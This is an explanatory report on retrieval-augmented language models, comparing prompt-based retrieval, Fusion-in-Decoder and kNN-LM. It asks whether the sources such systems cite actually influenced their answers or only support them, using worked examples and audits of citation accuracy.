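# Do the sources that retrieval-augmented language models cite explain their answers? A comparison with Fusion-in-Decoder and kNN-LM

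## How retrieved text reaches a language model's prediction

A retrieval-augmented language model is a language model with a search component that looks up passages in a collection of text, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals or the open web, while the model produces an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. Engineers add retrieval mainly because a model without it can't report yesterday's news or the contents of a client's private files, which weren't in its training data, and sometimes invents facts. An operator can update the text collection without any retraining, and the system can show users the passages it fetched, often as citations next to the answer.

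Retrieved passages can enter a language model's computation at several places, and it is hard to judge how much they affected an answer without knowing where they entered.

### Prediction without retrieval

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability, called the next-token probability, for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "What is the capital of Germany? The capital is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Berlin", perhaps a little on "Bonn" (the old West German capital), and almost none on "seven".

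The model has not looked anything up yet. It ranks "Berlin" highest because training adjusted its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, on text that mentioned the fact many times. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric memory ("parameters" is another word for weights), which Lewis and colleagues contrast with the non-parametric memory of a searchable index. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) cites a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval that correctly answered 36.6% of the questions in NaturalQuestions, a benchmark of real Google queries. The paper's own model, which had 770 million weights and used Wikipedia passages found by keyword search, reached 44.1%. The model with retrieval did better with far fewer weights, but the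 larger model still answered more than a third of the questions correctly without any source, and much larger models have followed since 2020.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. An attention layer computes a weight for each of the other tokens that a token may draw on, then adds information from them to its vector in proportion to those weights. After many such layers, a token's vector can carry information from tokens hundreds of positions away.

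### The retriever

The retriever selects a small set of passages from the collection. Older retrievers rank passages by the words they share with the question. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) instead trained two networks, one to turn questions into vectors and one to do the same for passages, so that a question's vector is close to the vectors of passages that answer it. They split English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and computed all the passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the system only has to compute the question's vector and return the passages with the nearest vectors, typically 20 to 100.

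The gain comes from matching questions to passages that use different words for the same idea. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* shares few words with a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron", but their vectors can still be close. On NaturalQuestions, the top 20 passages from vector search contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method. Many current systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings.

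For the question about Germany, a retriever might return the opening of an article on Berlin, a passage on Bonn and one on German reunification. It picks them because they resemble the question. In the basic pipeline, retrieval finishes before the model produces any tokens, so the retrieval of a passage is not evidence that it affected the answer. A passage can also resemble the question without helping to answer it. BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, tested retrievers on questions that require combining several statements, and the best one picked out only 47% of the statements needed.

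### Three points of entry

**In the prompt.** The simplest design puts the retrieved passages in the prompt with the question and runs the model as usual. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) showed that this substantially improves predictions without further training or changes to the model's architecture. A model used this way is a prompted model.

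Suppose the prompt contains the Berlin passage, the Bonn passage, the reunification passage and then the question. In a typical language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in every layer the vectors for the Bonn passage can draw on the Berlin passage, and the vectors for the question can draw on all three passages. By the time the model computes the probability that the next token is "Berlin", the same vectors combine the word "Berlin" from the first passage, the wording of the question and whatever association between Germany and Berlin the weights already hold.

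Retrieved passages change one another's vectors, and some of the best evidence for this comes from work on saving computing time. If many users' questions bring up the same passage, a server could process it once, store its internal vectors and reuse them, but the stored vectors would contain nothing from the other passages in the next prompt. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CacheRepair*, compared vectors computed passage by passage with vectors computed for the whole prompt together, on 256 questions and a small open model. The differences were large near the start of each passage and, in certain layers, extended throughout it. They also affected the answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the missing part and add it back, and across twelve combinations of model and dataset their largest networks raised the answer score (F1, a measure of word overlap with the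 correct answer) by 2.1 to 26.1 points over plain reuse. Two other papers on the same shortcut, *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) and *SIFT* (2026), also report worse answers and attribute them to the missing attention between passages.

Tracing an answer to a particular passage is harder because the vectors for the third passage in a prompt, for example, depend partly on the first two.

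**Between encoder and decoder.** Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave published in 2020, keeps the passages separate for longer. Its encoder turns input text into vectors, and its decoder produces the answer from those vectors token by token. The system joins a copy of the question to each passage and runs the encoder on each pair separately. In the example, the encoder runs once on the question with the Berlin passage, once with the Bonn passage, and once with the passage on reunification. The vectors for the Bonn passage are therefore influenced by the question but not by the Berlin passage.

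The system then joins all the vectors into one sequence. The decoder reads this sequence through cross-attention, the step in which it weighs and mixes the encoded tokens to produce the next token of the answer. This is the first step that combines information from different passages. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the encoder has no information about a passage's place in the list, so shuffling the passages doesn't change the prediction. In a prompt, shuffling changes which passages can influence how the model encodes the others.

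Izacard and Grave encoded the passages separately to save computation, not to make the model more transparent. The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the number of passages if it processes them all together, but only in proportion to that number if the encoder takes them one at a time. This made it practical to use 100 passages, and going from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by 3.5 points on NaturalQuestions and by 6 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. But separate encoding doesn't remove parametric memory. Izacard and Grave started from T5, a pretrained model of the same family as the one that scored 36.6% without retrieval, so the weights may have contributed to the answer "Berlin" here too.

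Surveys classify Fusion-in-Decoder differently. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as input augmentation, since the model still receives the passages as text and must encode them again for each question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places it one step deeper than the prompt. Either classification is defensible, but for tracing an answer, it matters more that the passages stay separate until they reach the decoder.

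**At the output.** The third design uses retrieved examples to change only the final next-token probabilities, leaving the input and inner layers unchanged. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbor language model", which works this way.

To build the datastore, the developers run the model once over a text collection. For every position in the text, they store the vector the model computed for the words so far, paired with the token that came next. As BehnamGhader and colleagues explain, a sentence of n words gives n − 1 pairs. For example, "Germany's capital is Berlin" gives three pairs, the last of which joins the vector for "Germany's capital is" with the token "Berlin".

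kNN-LM continues text and has no training in answering questions, so the example has to become a sentence to complete: "The capital of Germany is". The model computes its own next-token probabilities as usual, along with a vector for this context. A search then finds the stored vectors that lie closest to it, the neighbors, of which Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 at a time. Each neighbor adds weight to the token stored with it, more if it lies closer, and the system blends the result with the model's own probabilities in a fixed proportion. If most of the close neighbors carry "Berlin", the probability of "Berlin" goes up. For the next token the search starts again.

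The retrieved text never passes through the model's layers at this stage. A neighbor can affect later predictions only by helping to select a token that then becomes part of the context. This makes the neighbors' contribution unusually easy to separate out, but it also gives the model little opportunity to reason about what the search found, a drawback that *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) notes for output-level designs in general. In their main experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues built the datastore from the model's training text, so a neighbor might be one of the sentences from which the model learned the fact during training.

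### What deployed systems use

In 2026, retrieved text usually reaches the model through the prompt. Tang and colleagues call this the default, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the common form of the technique as software that splits the documents into chunks, finds those most similar to the question and inserts them into the prompt. Neither survey is a full count of products, but there is a practical reason to believe them, which is that customers who reach a commercial model over the internet can usually change only the prompt. Fusion-in-Decoder requires access to the model's inner layers, and kNN-LM requires its output probabilities. kNN-LM also needs a far larger index than the other designs, with an entry for every token in the collection instead of one per passage. These two older designs, from 2019 and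 2020, are useful here mostly because they separate things that a prompt mixes together.

Newer systems often use agentic retrieval, in which the model issues search requests itself, sometimes several times. The results usually still enter as text in a further prompt, but the model's weights now influence what the search finds. In HyDE, the extreme case, which Tang and colleagues describe, the model first writes a hypothetical answer, and the retriever looks for passages that resemble it. For the question about Germany, a draft that mentions Berlin will tend to bring back passages that mention Berlin, and these would then agree with the model's answer even if they had no effect on it.

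Showing the passages helps users check an answer. A user who doubts it can open the Berlin article and read that Berlin is the capital. BehnamGhader and colleagues write that retrieved knowledge can also give insight into what knowledge the model is using, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. They gave Flan-T5, a small instruction-trained model, a single statement sufficient to answer each question, then checked 50 of its responses by hand. Nine of the responses (18%) were not based on the statement. The percentage itself deserves little weight because the sample is small and the model is now several years old.

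The system built by Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of NaturalQuestions items correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. As they point out, it may have inferred some of these answers from clues in the passages, but the model's weights are the other obvious source. In one example, the passages and the weights both seem to contribute to a single title. While the system was writing about Hemingway, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly affected the word "Sun", but after that no single passage stood out in influence. A version of the model without retrieval completed the title when given only "The Sun".

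A system that answers "Berlin" and cites the Berlin article might have taken the word from the article, or it might have produced the word from its weights and attached a passage that happens to agree. Both cases look the same to the reader. Can a reader learn from a cited source why the system gave its answer?

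## Support, influence and faithfulness

A citation can be good in two separate ways, and the report's question has a different answer for each. In the Berlin example, the cited passage *supports* the statement if a reader who trusts the passage has reason to accept the statement. It *influenced* the answer if replacing it with other text would have changed what the model wrote, or at least the probability the model gave "Berlin".

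Support is a relation between a source and a statement, so anyone who has both texts can judge it, whether a model or a person wrote the statement. Influence depends on what happened inside the system when it produced a particular answer, which the answer itself usually doesn't reveal. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it an unverified assumption that cited documents influenced the statements they accompany.

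Plausibility, which is different again, is how convincing an explanation seems to its readers. Readers can find a citation convincing without opening it. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. In one case a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told her to keep the child awake and cited several pages. None of them gave that instruction, but the links probably made the advice look well founded.

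### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers use "faithful" in two senses, and it isn't always clear from a paper which one its results are about.

In work on RAG, "faithfulness" usually means that the answer agrees with the retrieved text, which is the same thing as support. RAGAS, a prominent toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, has a metric called faithfulness, as Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepTRACE*, their audit of AI search products. A model that ignored its passages could still get a perfect score on this kind of metric if its answer happened to agree with them.

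In interpretability research, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. In their survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) stress that a faithful explanation must identify what caused the prediction, because a model can have a fact available without using it.

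The two senses of faithfulness call for opposite methods. If faithfulness means agreement with a passage, human judgment is the natural standard, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues hired annotators to check their automatic judge. If it means matching the model's process, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgment. They argue that people who could see whether an explanation matched the process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so people rate plausibility instead. They also reject human-provided correct answers as a standard, since a good explanation should account for the model's mistakes too.

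The term "citation fidelity" can also be mistaken for faithfulness. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a tool that scores it by checking whether the titles of the cited documents match a list of expected titles. Precision is the share of cited titles that match an expected one, recall is the share of expected titles that the model cited, and the final score combines them. In the looser of two settings, titles match if they share about a third of their words (0.34 on a scale where 1 means the same set of words). The score does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The tool measures influence separately, by removing a document and checking whether the answer or the citations change. Removing a cited document will normally change the citations because the model can no longer cite it, so only a change in the answer is good evidence that the model had relied on it.

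The term "causal" can also mislead. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) reserves "causal faithfulness" for cases where the prediction depends on the explanation itself, so the model must write the explanation first. A citation marker at the end of a sentence can't have caused the sentence. The marker is only a report that the passage affected the sentence, and the causal question about citations is whether it did.

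### A definition for citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, combined the two ideas. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited passage is among those the system retrieved as context for the model;
- the passage supports the claim (they call this correctness);
- the passage causally affected the claim.

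Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that support it. The retrieval condition excludes these citations, and Wallat and colleagues count them as unfaithful by design, however well they fit. The condition also excludes citations to pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated, and that many benchmarks of support never check whether the cited address exists.

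Wallat and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the support and causation conditions to the *statement*, the words to which the citation is attached. The 2025 version applies them to the *claim* those words stand for. The change matters because the cited words are often very short. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the biggest penguin and attaches a citation to the single word "tallest". Almost any passage about tall things contains that word, but far fewer support the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

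Wallat and colleagues concede that the definition is abstract, so they add two concrete conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one in another way, for instance from another passage or from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant passages to the prompt, the citation should still point to the same passage, as long as the answer stays the same.

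Both are weaker tests than they look. Suppose an experimenter changes "Berlin" to "Munich" in the cited passage and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may never have used the passage, or it may have used the original passage and fallen back on its weights when the text changed, which the condition allows. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. Wallat and colleagues left this condition untested because they thought current techniques couldn't show enough of the model's internal process.

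Wallat and colleagues tested the condition that adding irrelevant passages shouldn't change a citation, and found many failures in a model that its developer had trained to cite. But passing this test would be little evidence of faithfulness, because a model could answer from memory, then search the passages carefully and cite the one that states the fact. Irrelevant additions wouldn't distract it, and the citation would still be unfaithful. A failure is also slightly ambiguous, because passages in a prompt affect one another's vectors. An addition might change which passage the model uses, and the new citation might then be accurate. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes this doesn't happen.

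### Hard cases

Their main example is a question about Germany with two retrieved passages. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". The table lists the possible verdicts, with a fourth case based on a passage about Bonn.

| What happened | Support | Influence | Faithful citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the answer from the capital passage and cited it | yes | yes | yes |
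| The model answered from memory and cited the capital passage because it agreed | yes | no | no |
| The model answered from memory and cited the night-life passage because it contains "Berlin" | no | no | no |
| A passage saying that Bonn is no longer the capital steered the model toward "Berlin", and the model cited it | no | yes | no |

A reader who opens the night-life passage can see that the citation is bad, but can't tell apart the two citations of the capital passage. Wallat and colleagues call the citation attached to a remembered answer post-rationalized but correct, or right for the wrong reason.

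If the search returns the Berlin article and an encyclopedia entry on Germany, and both name the capital, the model can still answer from one when the other is removed. If influence means that the answer would have changed without the passage, neither passage had any influence, even if the answer would have disappeared without both. This is overdetermination, where each of several sources is sufficient, so removing one changes little. The model's weights can be one of those sources, and for a fact as well known as Germany's capital they almost certainly are.

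Many tests of explanations assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, and they describe it as common practice without endorsing it. Overdetermination breaks the assumption because, when two passages are duplicates, what one adds depends on whether the other is there. Wallat and colleagues' definition can handle this in principle, since a model that switches to other evidence after an alteration has still changed how it reached the answer. However, the switch can't be detected from the answer alone.

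A passage can confirm what the model could already answer. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 with no passages and 0.99 with the capital passage in the prompt. The wording of the answer is the same either way, and the definition doesn't settle whether such a small rise in probability counts as influence. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since no explanation is likely to meet a strict yes-or-no standard. This case seems to me a good reason to agree.

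Editing a passage can also give a different result from removing it. The model still writes "Berlin" without the capital passage, so the passage looks unnecessary. If the passage is edited to name Munich, the same model might write "Munich", which makes the passage look decisive. Both results can be right, because removing the passage tests whether the model needed one that agrees with its weights, while editing it tests whether the model would follow one that contradicts them. A model that checks its first guess against the passages and drops the guess when they disagree is using them in some way. Wallat and colleagues describe post-rationalization as a search for support "in some shallow way", such as matching words, but they don't distinguish this from a real check.

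When an answer does come from memory, they recommend leaving the citation out or naming "model memory" as the source. Earlier work on citations mostly encouraged citing as many statements as possible.

Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness gives an odd result for the Bonn passage in the table. The passage doesn't state the answer, but if Bonn is no longer the capital, Berlin is the obvious alternative, and a model could rely heavily on that hint. A citation to the passage would then accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, which makes it faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Under Wallat and colleagues' definition it is unfaithful, because the passage doesn't support the claim. They list support and accuracy about the model's process as separate criteria for a good citation, but their definition of faithfulness requires support as well.

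That is a reasonable choice for citations, since a reader who clicks on a source expects to find the claim there. But even when every citation is faithful, the set can omit a passage that strongly influenced the answer. An engineer who wants to know why the system answered "Berlin" also needs to know about the Bonn passage.

### Is support enough?

The argument for requiring only that a citation support the answer is that readers usually want to know whether a statement is true. A doctor who remembers a drug's dose may look up a reference only when writing it down. Her colleagues will check that the reference gives that dose, and they won't care where she learned it. A model does the same thing when it answers from its weights and then finds a passage that states the fact. The reader can open the passage and settle the matter, but no one can settle a claim about the model's internal process.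 On this view, the advice to drop citations from remembered answers is harmful because it would take away a source the reader could have checked.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) comes close to this position. It concerns deep research agents, which search over many steps and write long reports, and it argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence, that contradictions should stay visible, and that checking should take little effort. It treats a log of the agent's actions as insufficient, because such a log often doesn't show which source supports which claim. The paper doesn't argue that influence is irrelevant, but a perfect record of influence would have the same problem, since a reader could know exactly which passages influenced the model and still not know whether the claim is true.

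Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each of a model's answers by highlighting random content words if the answer is right and random punctuation if it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, although none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. They meant the example as a warning not to infer faithfulness from users' performance, but it also shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

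People use citations for more than checking one sentence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and tests this by asking observers to predict the model's output on a slightly changed question, with and without the explanation. For example, a shop's assistant might tell customers they have 30 days to return a product and cite the current policy, which supports the answer. If the assistant took "30 days" from the policy, then changing the policy to 14 days should change the answer. If the number came from the model's weights, because 30 days is a common return period, the assistant may keep saying 30 after the edit, and checking the original citation would not have revealed this.

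Faithfulness also matters for debugging, because the fix for a wrong answer might be to correct a document, improve the retriever or change the model. An engineer who trusts an unfaithful citation will try the wrong fix first.

Influence also matters to ordinary readers when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a search returns five passages on whether a treatment works, and one says yes while four say no. A model whose weights favor "yes" can write "yes" and cite the one passage that agrees. That citation passes any test of support. A reader who opens it finds the claim and has no reason to suspect that the model chose the source to fit the answer. I think this is the strongest objection to relying on support alone, although a requirement to show contradicting evidence, as in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, would answer much of it without measuring influence.

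Wallat and colleagues put more weight on law and medicine, where documents are complex and a simple check of support may not be enough. They want systems to guarantee that the model used the documents it cites, so that users can judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. The difficulty they describe is real, but showing influence only partly solves it. A model can rely on a court ruling and misread it, so someone still has to check whether the ruling supports what the model wrote.

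Support seems to be enough for a reader who opens the source to check a single uncontested fact. People who maintain or audit a system need to know about influence. Most readers neither open the source nor maintain or audit the system. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who get an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources. These readers trust that the page supports the claim, and how safe that is depends on how often cited pages do.

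### How often citations support their claims

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews give very different figures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 small factual claims, compared each with the text of the cited pages, and judged 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with about 4% of all claims, and the retrieved text didn't address another 7%. Support was largely unrelated to source quality, so citing more reputable sites wouldn't by itself fix the problem.

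Agnoli and colleagues collected their overviews in September, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

The studies differ in their questions, their units (small claims in one, whole statements in the other) and their automatic judges, so the gap doesn't show that the product got worse between April and September. Long medical questions may be harder than trending searches. Judging errors also matter a good deal. When Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 statements by hand, their classifier's results differed from the human judgments on 19, and in 16 of those people found support that the classifier had missed. The 56.7% includes a correction for such errors. Another bias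 probably raised the rate. When one of a statement's cited pages was unreadable, Agnoli and colleagues counted the statement as supported if another page supported it, but otherwise left it out of the calculation instead of counting it as unsupported.

Neither figure measures influence. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, which found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across the 2025 products it covered, shows why. For each answer, they made a grid with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A language model then read each source and marked whether it supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgments in all. Its marks had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, so the grid is only moderately reliable even as a measure of support. The grid also depends only on the finished answer and its sources, so it would be the same whether the product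 had read the pages closely or attached them afterwards.

A system that answered everything from its weights could score 100% for support if it was very good at finding pages that agreed with it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because an unsupported claim may come from the weights, from a page the system read but didn't cite, or from a misreading of the page it did cite. Agnoli and colleagues found that the accuracy of an overview, as graded against the physicians' criteria, was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. That is roughly what one would expect if much of the content came from somewhere other than the cited pages, but it might also happen if the pages were often incomplete or wrong.

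To measure influence, an experimenter has to change what the model reads and run it again. Researchers who run the models themselves can do this, and they find unfaithful citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports a rate of roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The auditors of Google's overviews could only collect finished answers and compare them with the pages cited.

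## kNN-LM: retrieved neighbors as terms in the probability

kNN-LM computes each next-token probability as a sum, and every retrieved neighbor supplies one term of it. With a prompted model, researchers can only estimate what a passage contributed, by removing it or by looking for traces inside the model. With kNN-LM they can read the contribution off the calculation. The design dates from 2019, but it gives the idea that retrieved sources explain an answer about the best chance it could have.

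### From stored contexts to a probability

The datastore pairs a vector for each context in a text collection with the token that followed it. An ordinary trained language model, called the base model, produces the vectors. In Khandelwal and colleagues' main experiments, each vector was 1,024 numbers from the model's last layer. The collection was WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens, so the datastore held about 103 million pairs.

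The search measures closeness by squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers in two vectors. Comparing the current context with all 103 million stored vectors at every token would take too long, so the search software sorts the vectors into 4,096 clusters in advance and takes the 1,024 neighbors from the 32 clusters nearest to the context.

The system then turns distances into weights. A neighbor at distance d gets the weight e^(−d), which shrinks quickly as d grows, and the system divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. (This operation is a softmax over the negative distances.) Adding up the weights of all neighbors that carry the same token gives that token's probability according to the neighbors:

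$$p_{kNN}(y|x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

Here x is the context, y is a candidate for the next token, and neighbor i has distance dᵢ and stored token vᵢ. A token that no neighbor carries gets zero. The last step blends this with the base model's own probability:

$$p(y|x) = \lambda\, p_{kNN}(y|x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{LM}(y|x)$$

The developers choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by trying several values on held-out text.

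On WikiText-103 this lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, with a best λ of 0.25. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 18.65 roughly corresponds to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. When a model trained on Wikipedia had to predict text from books, using a datastore built from other books, the best λ was 0.65 and perplexity fell from 34.84 to 20.47.

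### A worked example

Suppose the context is "The capital of Germany is", and the search returns three neighbors instead of 1,024. Their squared distances are 1, 2 and 3, and their tokens are "Berlin", "Berlin" and "Munich". The base model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.60, and λ is 0.25.

| Source | Distance | Token | e^(−d) | Weight among neighbors | Term in the final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
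| Nearest neighbor | 1 | Berlin | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.166 |
| Middle neighbor | 2 | Berlin | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.061 |
| Farthest neighbor | 3 | Munich | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.023 (for "Munich") |
| Base model | – | Berlin | – | – | 0.450 |

The probability of "Berlin" is 0.166 + 0.061 + 0.450, or about 0.677. The neighbors supply about 34% of it and the base model the other 66%.

These figures are exact, but they depend heavily on λ, which the developers picked because it worked well on average. With λ = 0.65, as in the book experiment, the same neighbors at the same distances would give "Berlin" a probability of 0.801 and account for 74% of it.

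They also leave out how close the neighbors are to the context. Adding 100 to each of the three distances would leave every weight in the table unchanged, because a softmax depends only on the differences between them. Three near-copies of the context and three barely related sentences can therefore get identical shares. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* by letting λ vary. They sorted predictions into 32 groups by how similar the top neighbor was to the context, and tuned a separate λ for each group. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell further, from 16.12 to 15.50. With an adaptive λ, a large share for the neighbors usually means that the search found something similar, so the share is more informative as an explanation.

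### What removing a neighbor changes

Deleting the nearest neighbor lowers the probability of "Berlin" by only about 0.045, although that neighbor contributes 0.166 to it. The remaining neighbors' weights must again add up to 1, so the weight of the middle neighbor, which also carries "Berlin", rises from 0.245 to 0.731. Its term rises from 0.061 to 0.183, which offsets most of the lost contribution.

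In general, if a neighbor with weight w carries a token whose probability among the neighbors is P, deleting it and renormalizing lowers the final probability by

$$\lambda w \cdot \frac{1-P}{1-w}$$

The factor λw is the neighbor's exact contribution. The fraction equals 1 only if no other neighbor carries the token, and it equals 0 if they all do. If the farthest neighbor had also carried "Berlin", deleting the nearest one would not have changed the probability, although the nearest neighbor's term would still have been 0.166. This overdetermination follows from the arithmetic alone.

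A neighbor can also affect a token's probability without adding a term to it. The neighbor with "Munich" has no term in the probability of "Berlin", but deleting it raises that probability from 0.677 to 0.700.

In a running system, the search would replace the deleted neighbor with the next closest pair. If that pair lies at distance 4, deleting the nearest neighbor lowers the probability by 0.039 when the new pair's token is "Berlin" and by 0.061 when it is "Munich". The measured effect of one neighbor therefore depends partly on a stored sentence that played no role in the original prediction. With 1,024 neighbors, the replacement will usually have very little weight, and the neighbors already in the list matter much more. Drozdov and colleagues point out that WikiText-103 contains a good deal of duplicated text, so another copy of a deleted sentence may well be there to supply the same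 token.

The neighbors supply 0.227 of the probability, but turning retrieval off lowers it by only 0.077, to 0.600, because the base model's prediction then gets full weight instead of 75%.

The exact share describes how the system computed this probability, and the removal effect describes what it would have computed with a different datastore. I don't think any one of these numbers is the correct one. The previous section defined influence as the removal effect, so measuring a sentence's influence requires deleting it and recomputing, even in kNN-LM, where the share is visible. In kNN-LM, this recomputation is exact and takes little compute. Experimenters who remove passages from a prompt also get a removal effect, but they have no exact share to compare it with.

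### Does kNN-LM explain itself?

Neighbor-based models have long had a reputation for being interpretable. Khandelwal and colleagues note that interpretability was a main motive for similar models in computer vision. For kNN-LM the argument would go like this:

- The final probability is exactly the sum of the neighbors' terms and the base model's term.
- At the moment of prediction, the retrieved text affects the probability only through those terms, since it never enters the model's layers.
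- Each term leads back to one position in one document.
- Therefore a list of the neighbors and their terms is a complete and accurate account of what retrieval contributed to that token.

Retrieved neighbors are terms in kNN-LM's probability, so they explain part of its output. In some cases the explanation is satisfying and unusually specific. Khandelwal and colleagues show a test passage about the Natives, a New Zealand rugby team of 1888–89, which breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development", to which the base model gave a probability of only 0.124. One stored sentence, which describes the lasting impact of the team's captain and also continues with "development", received 0.998 of the weight among the neighbors. Other neighbors also contained "impact on the", but continued with words such as "district" or "game" and received almost no weight.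 With λ at 0.25, the final probability of "development" is about 0.34, and that one stored sentence supplies nearly three quarters of it.

The trouble is that the conclusion covers only what retrieval contributed to one token, and people who ask for an explanation usually want more.

**Most of the probability may come from the base model.** With λ at 0.25, the neighbors can contribute at most 0.25 to a token's probability. Any token with a final probability above 0.5 therefore gets more than half of it from the base model, and there is no account of that part, as with any other language model. The largest share that the neighbors can explain shrinks further as the final probability rises.

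The list of neighbors doesn't explain why two contexts lie close together. The distances come from vectors computed by the base model, which are as hard to interpret as anything else in the network. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six versions of these vectors, taken from different points in the last layer, and validation perplexity ranged from 16.06 to 17.14. Each version defines its own distances, so the same sentence could have different neighbors depending on a technical choice that readers would never hear about.

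Sometimes a reader can see at once why a neighbor is close to the context, because it repeats part of the same text. Drozdov and colleagues rebuilt the WikiText-103 datastore without any stretch of eight or more words that also appeared in the test text. Perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, compared with 18.65 for the base model, so about three quarters of the benefit had come from text that partly repeated the test passages. But on PG-19, a collection of older books, the same filter removed only about 15% of the benefit. In one example from that collection, Thoreau writes that he floated down a river's "historic" stream, and "stream" is the word to be predicted. The neighbor that supplied this word ranked 42nd and described two small sailing craft making their way up a "majestic" stream. The passages are clearly similar once they are compared, but it's hard to know whether that similarity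 is why their vectors are close.

A thousand neighbors are too many to read, and when the weight is spread out, even the nearest few explain very little. Khandelwal and colleagues include a passage about a mushroom that stops at "In age, it", where the correct next word is "develops". The nearest neighbor has 3.1% of the weight, and the next two, whose next words are "generally" and "has", have 2.9% and 2.8%.

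This objection worries me less than the others, because developers could mostly fix it by retrieving few enough neighbors for a person to read. In Drozdov and colleagues' experiments, a system with eight neighbors and an adaptive λ reached a validation perplexity of 16.19, compared with 16.06 for the original design, which used 1,024 neighbors and a fixed λ, and 17.96 for the base model. Eight neighbors therefore kept about 93% of the improvement, although that figure is slightly inflated because the researchers tuned λ on the same text.

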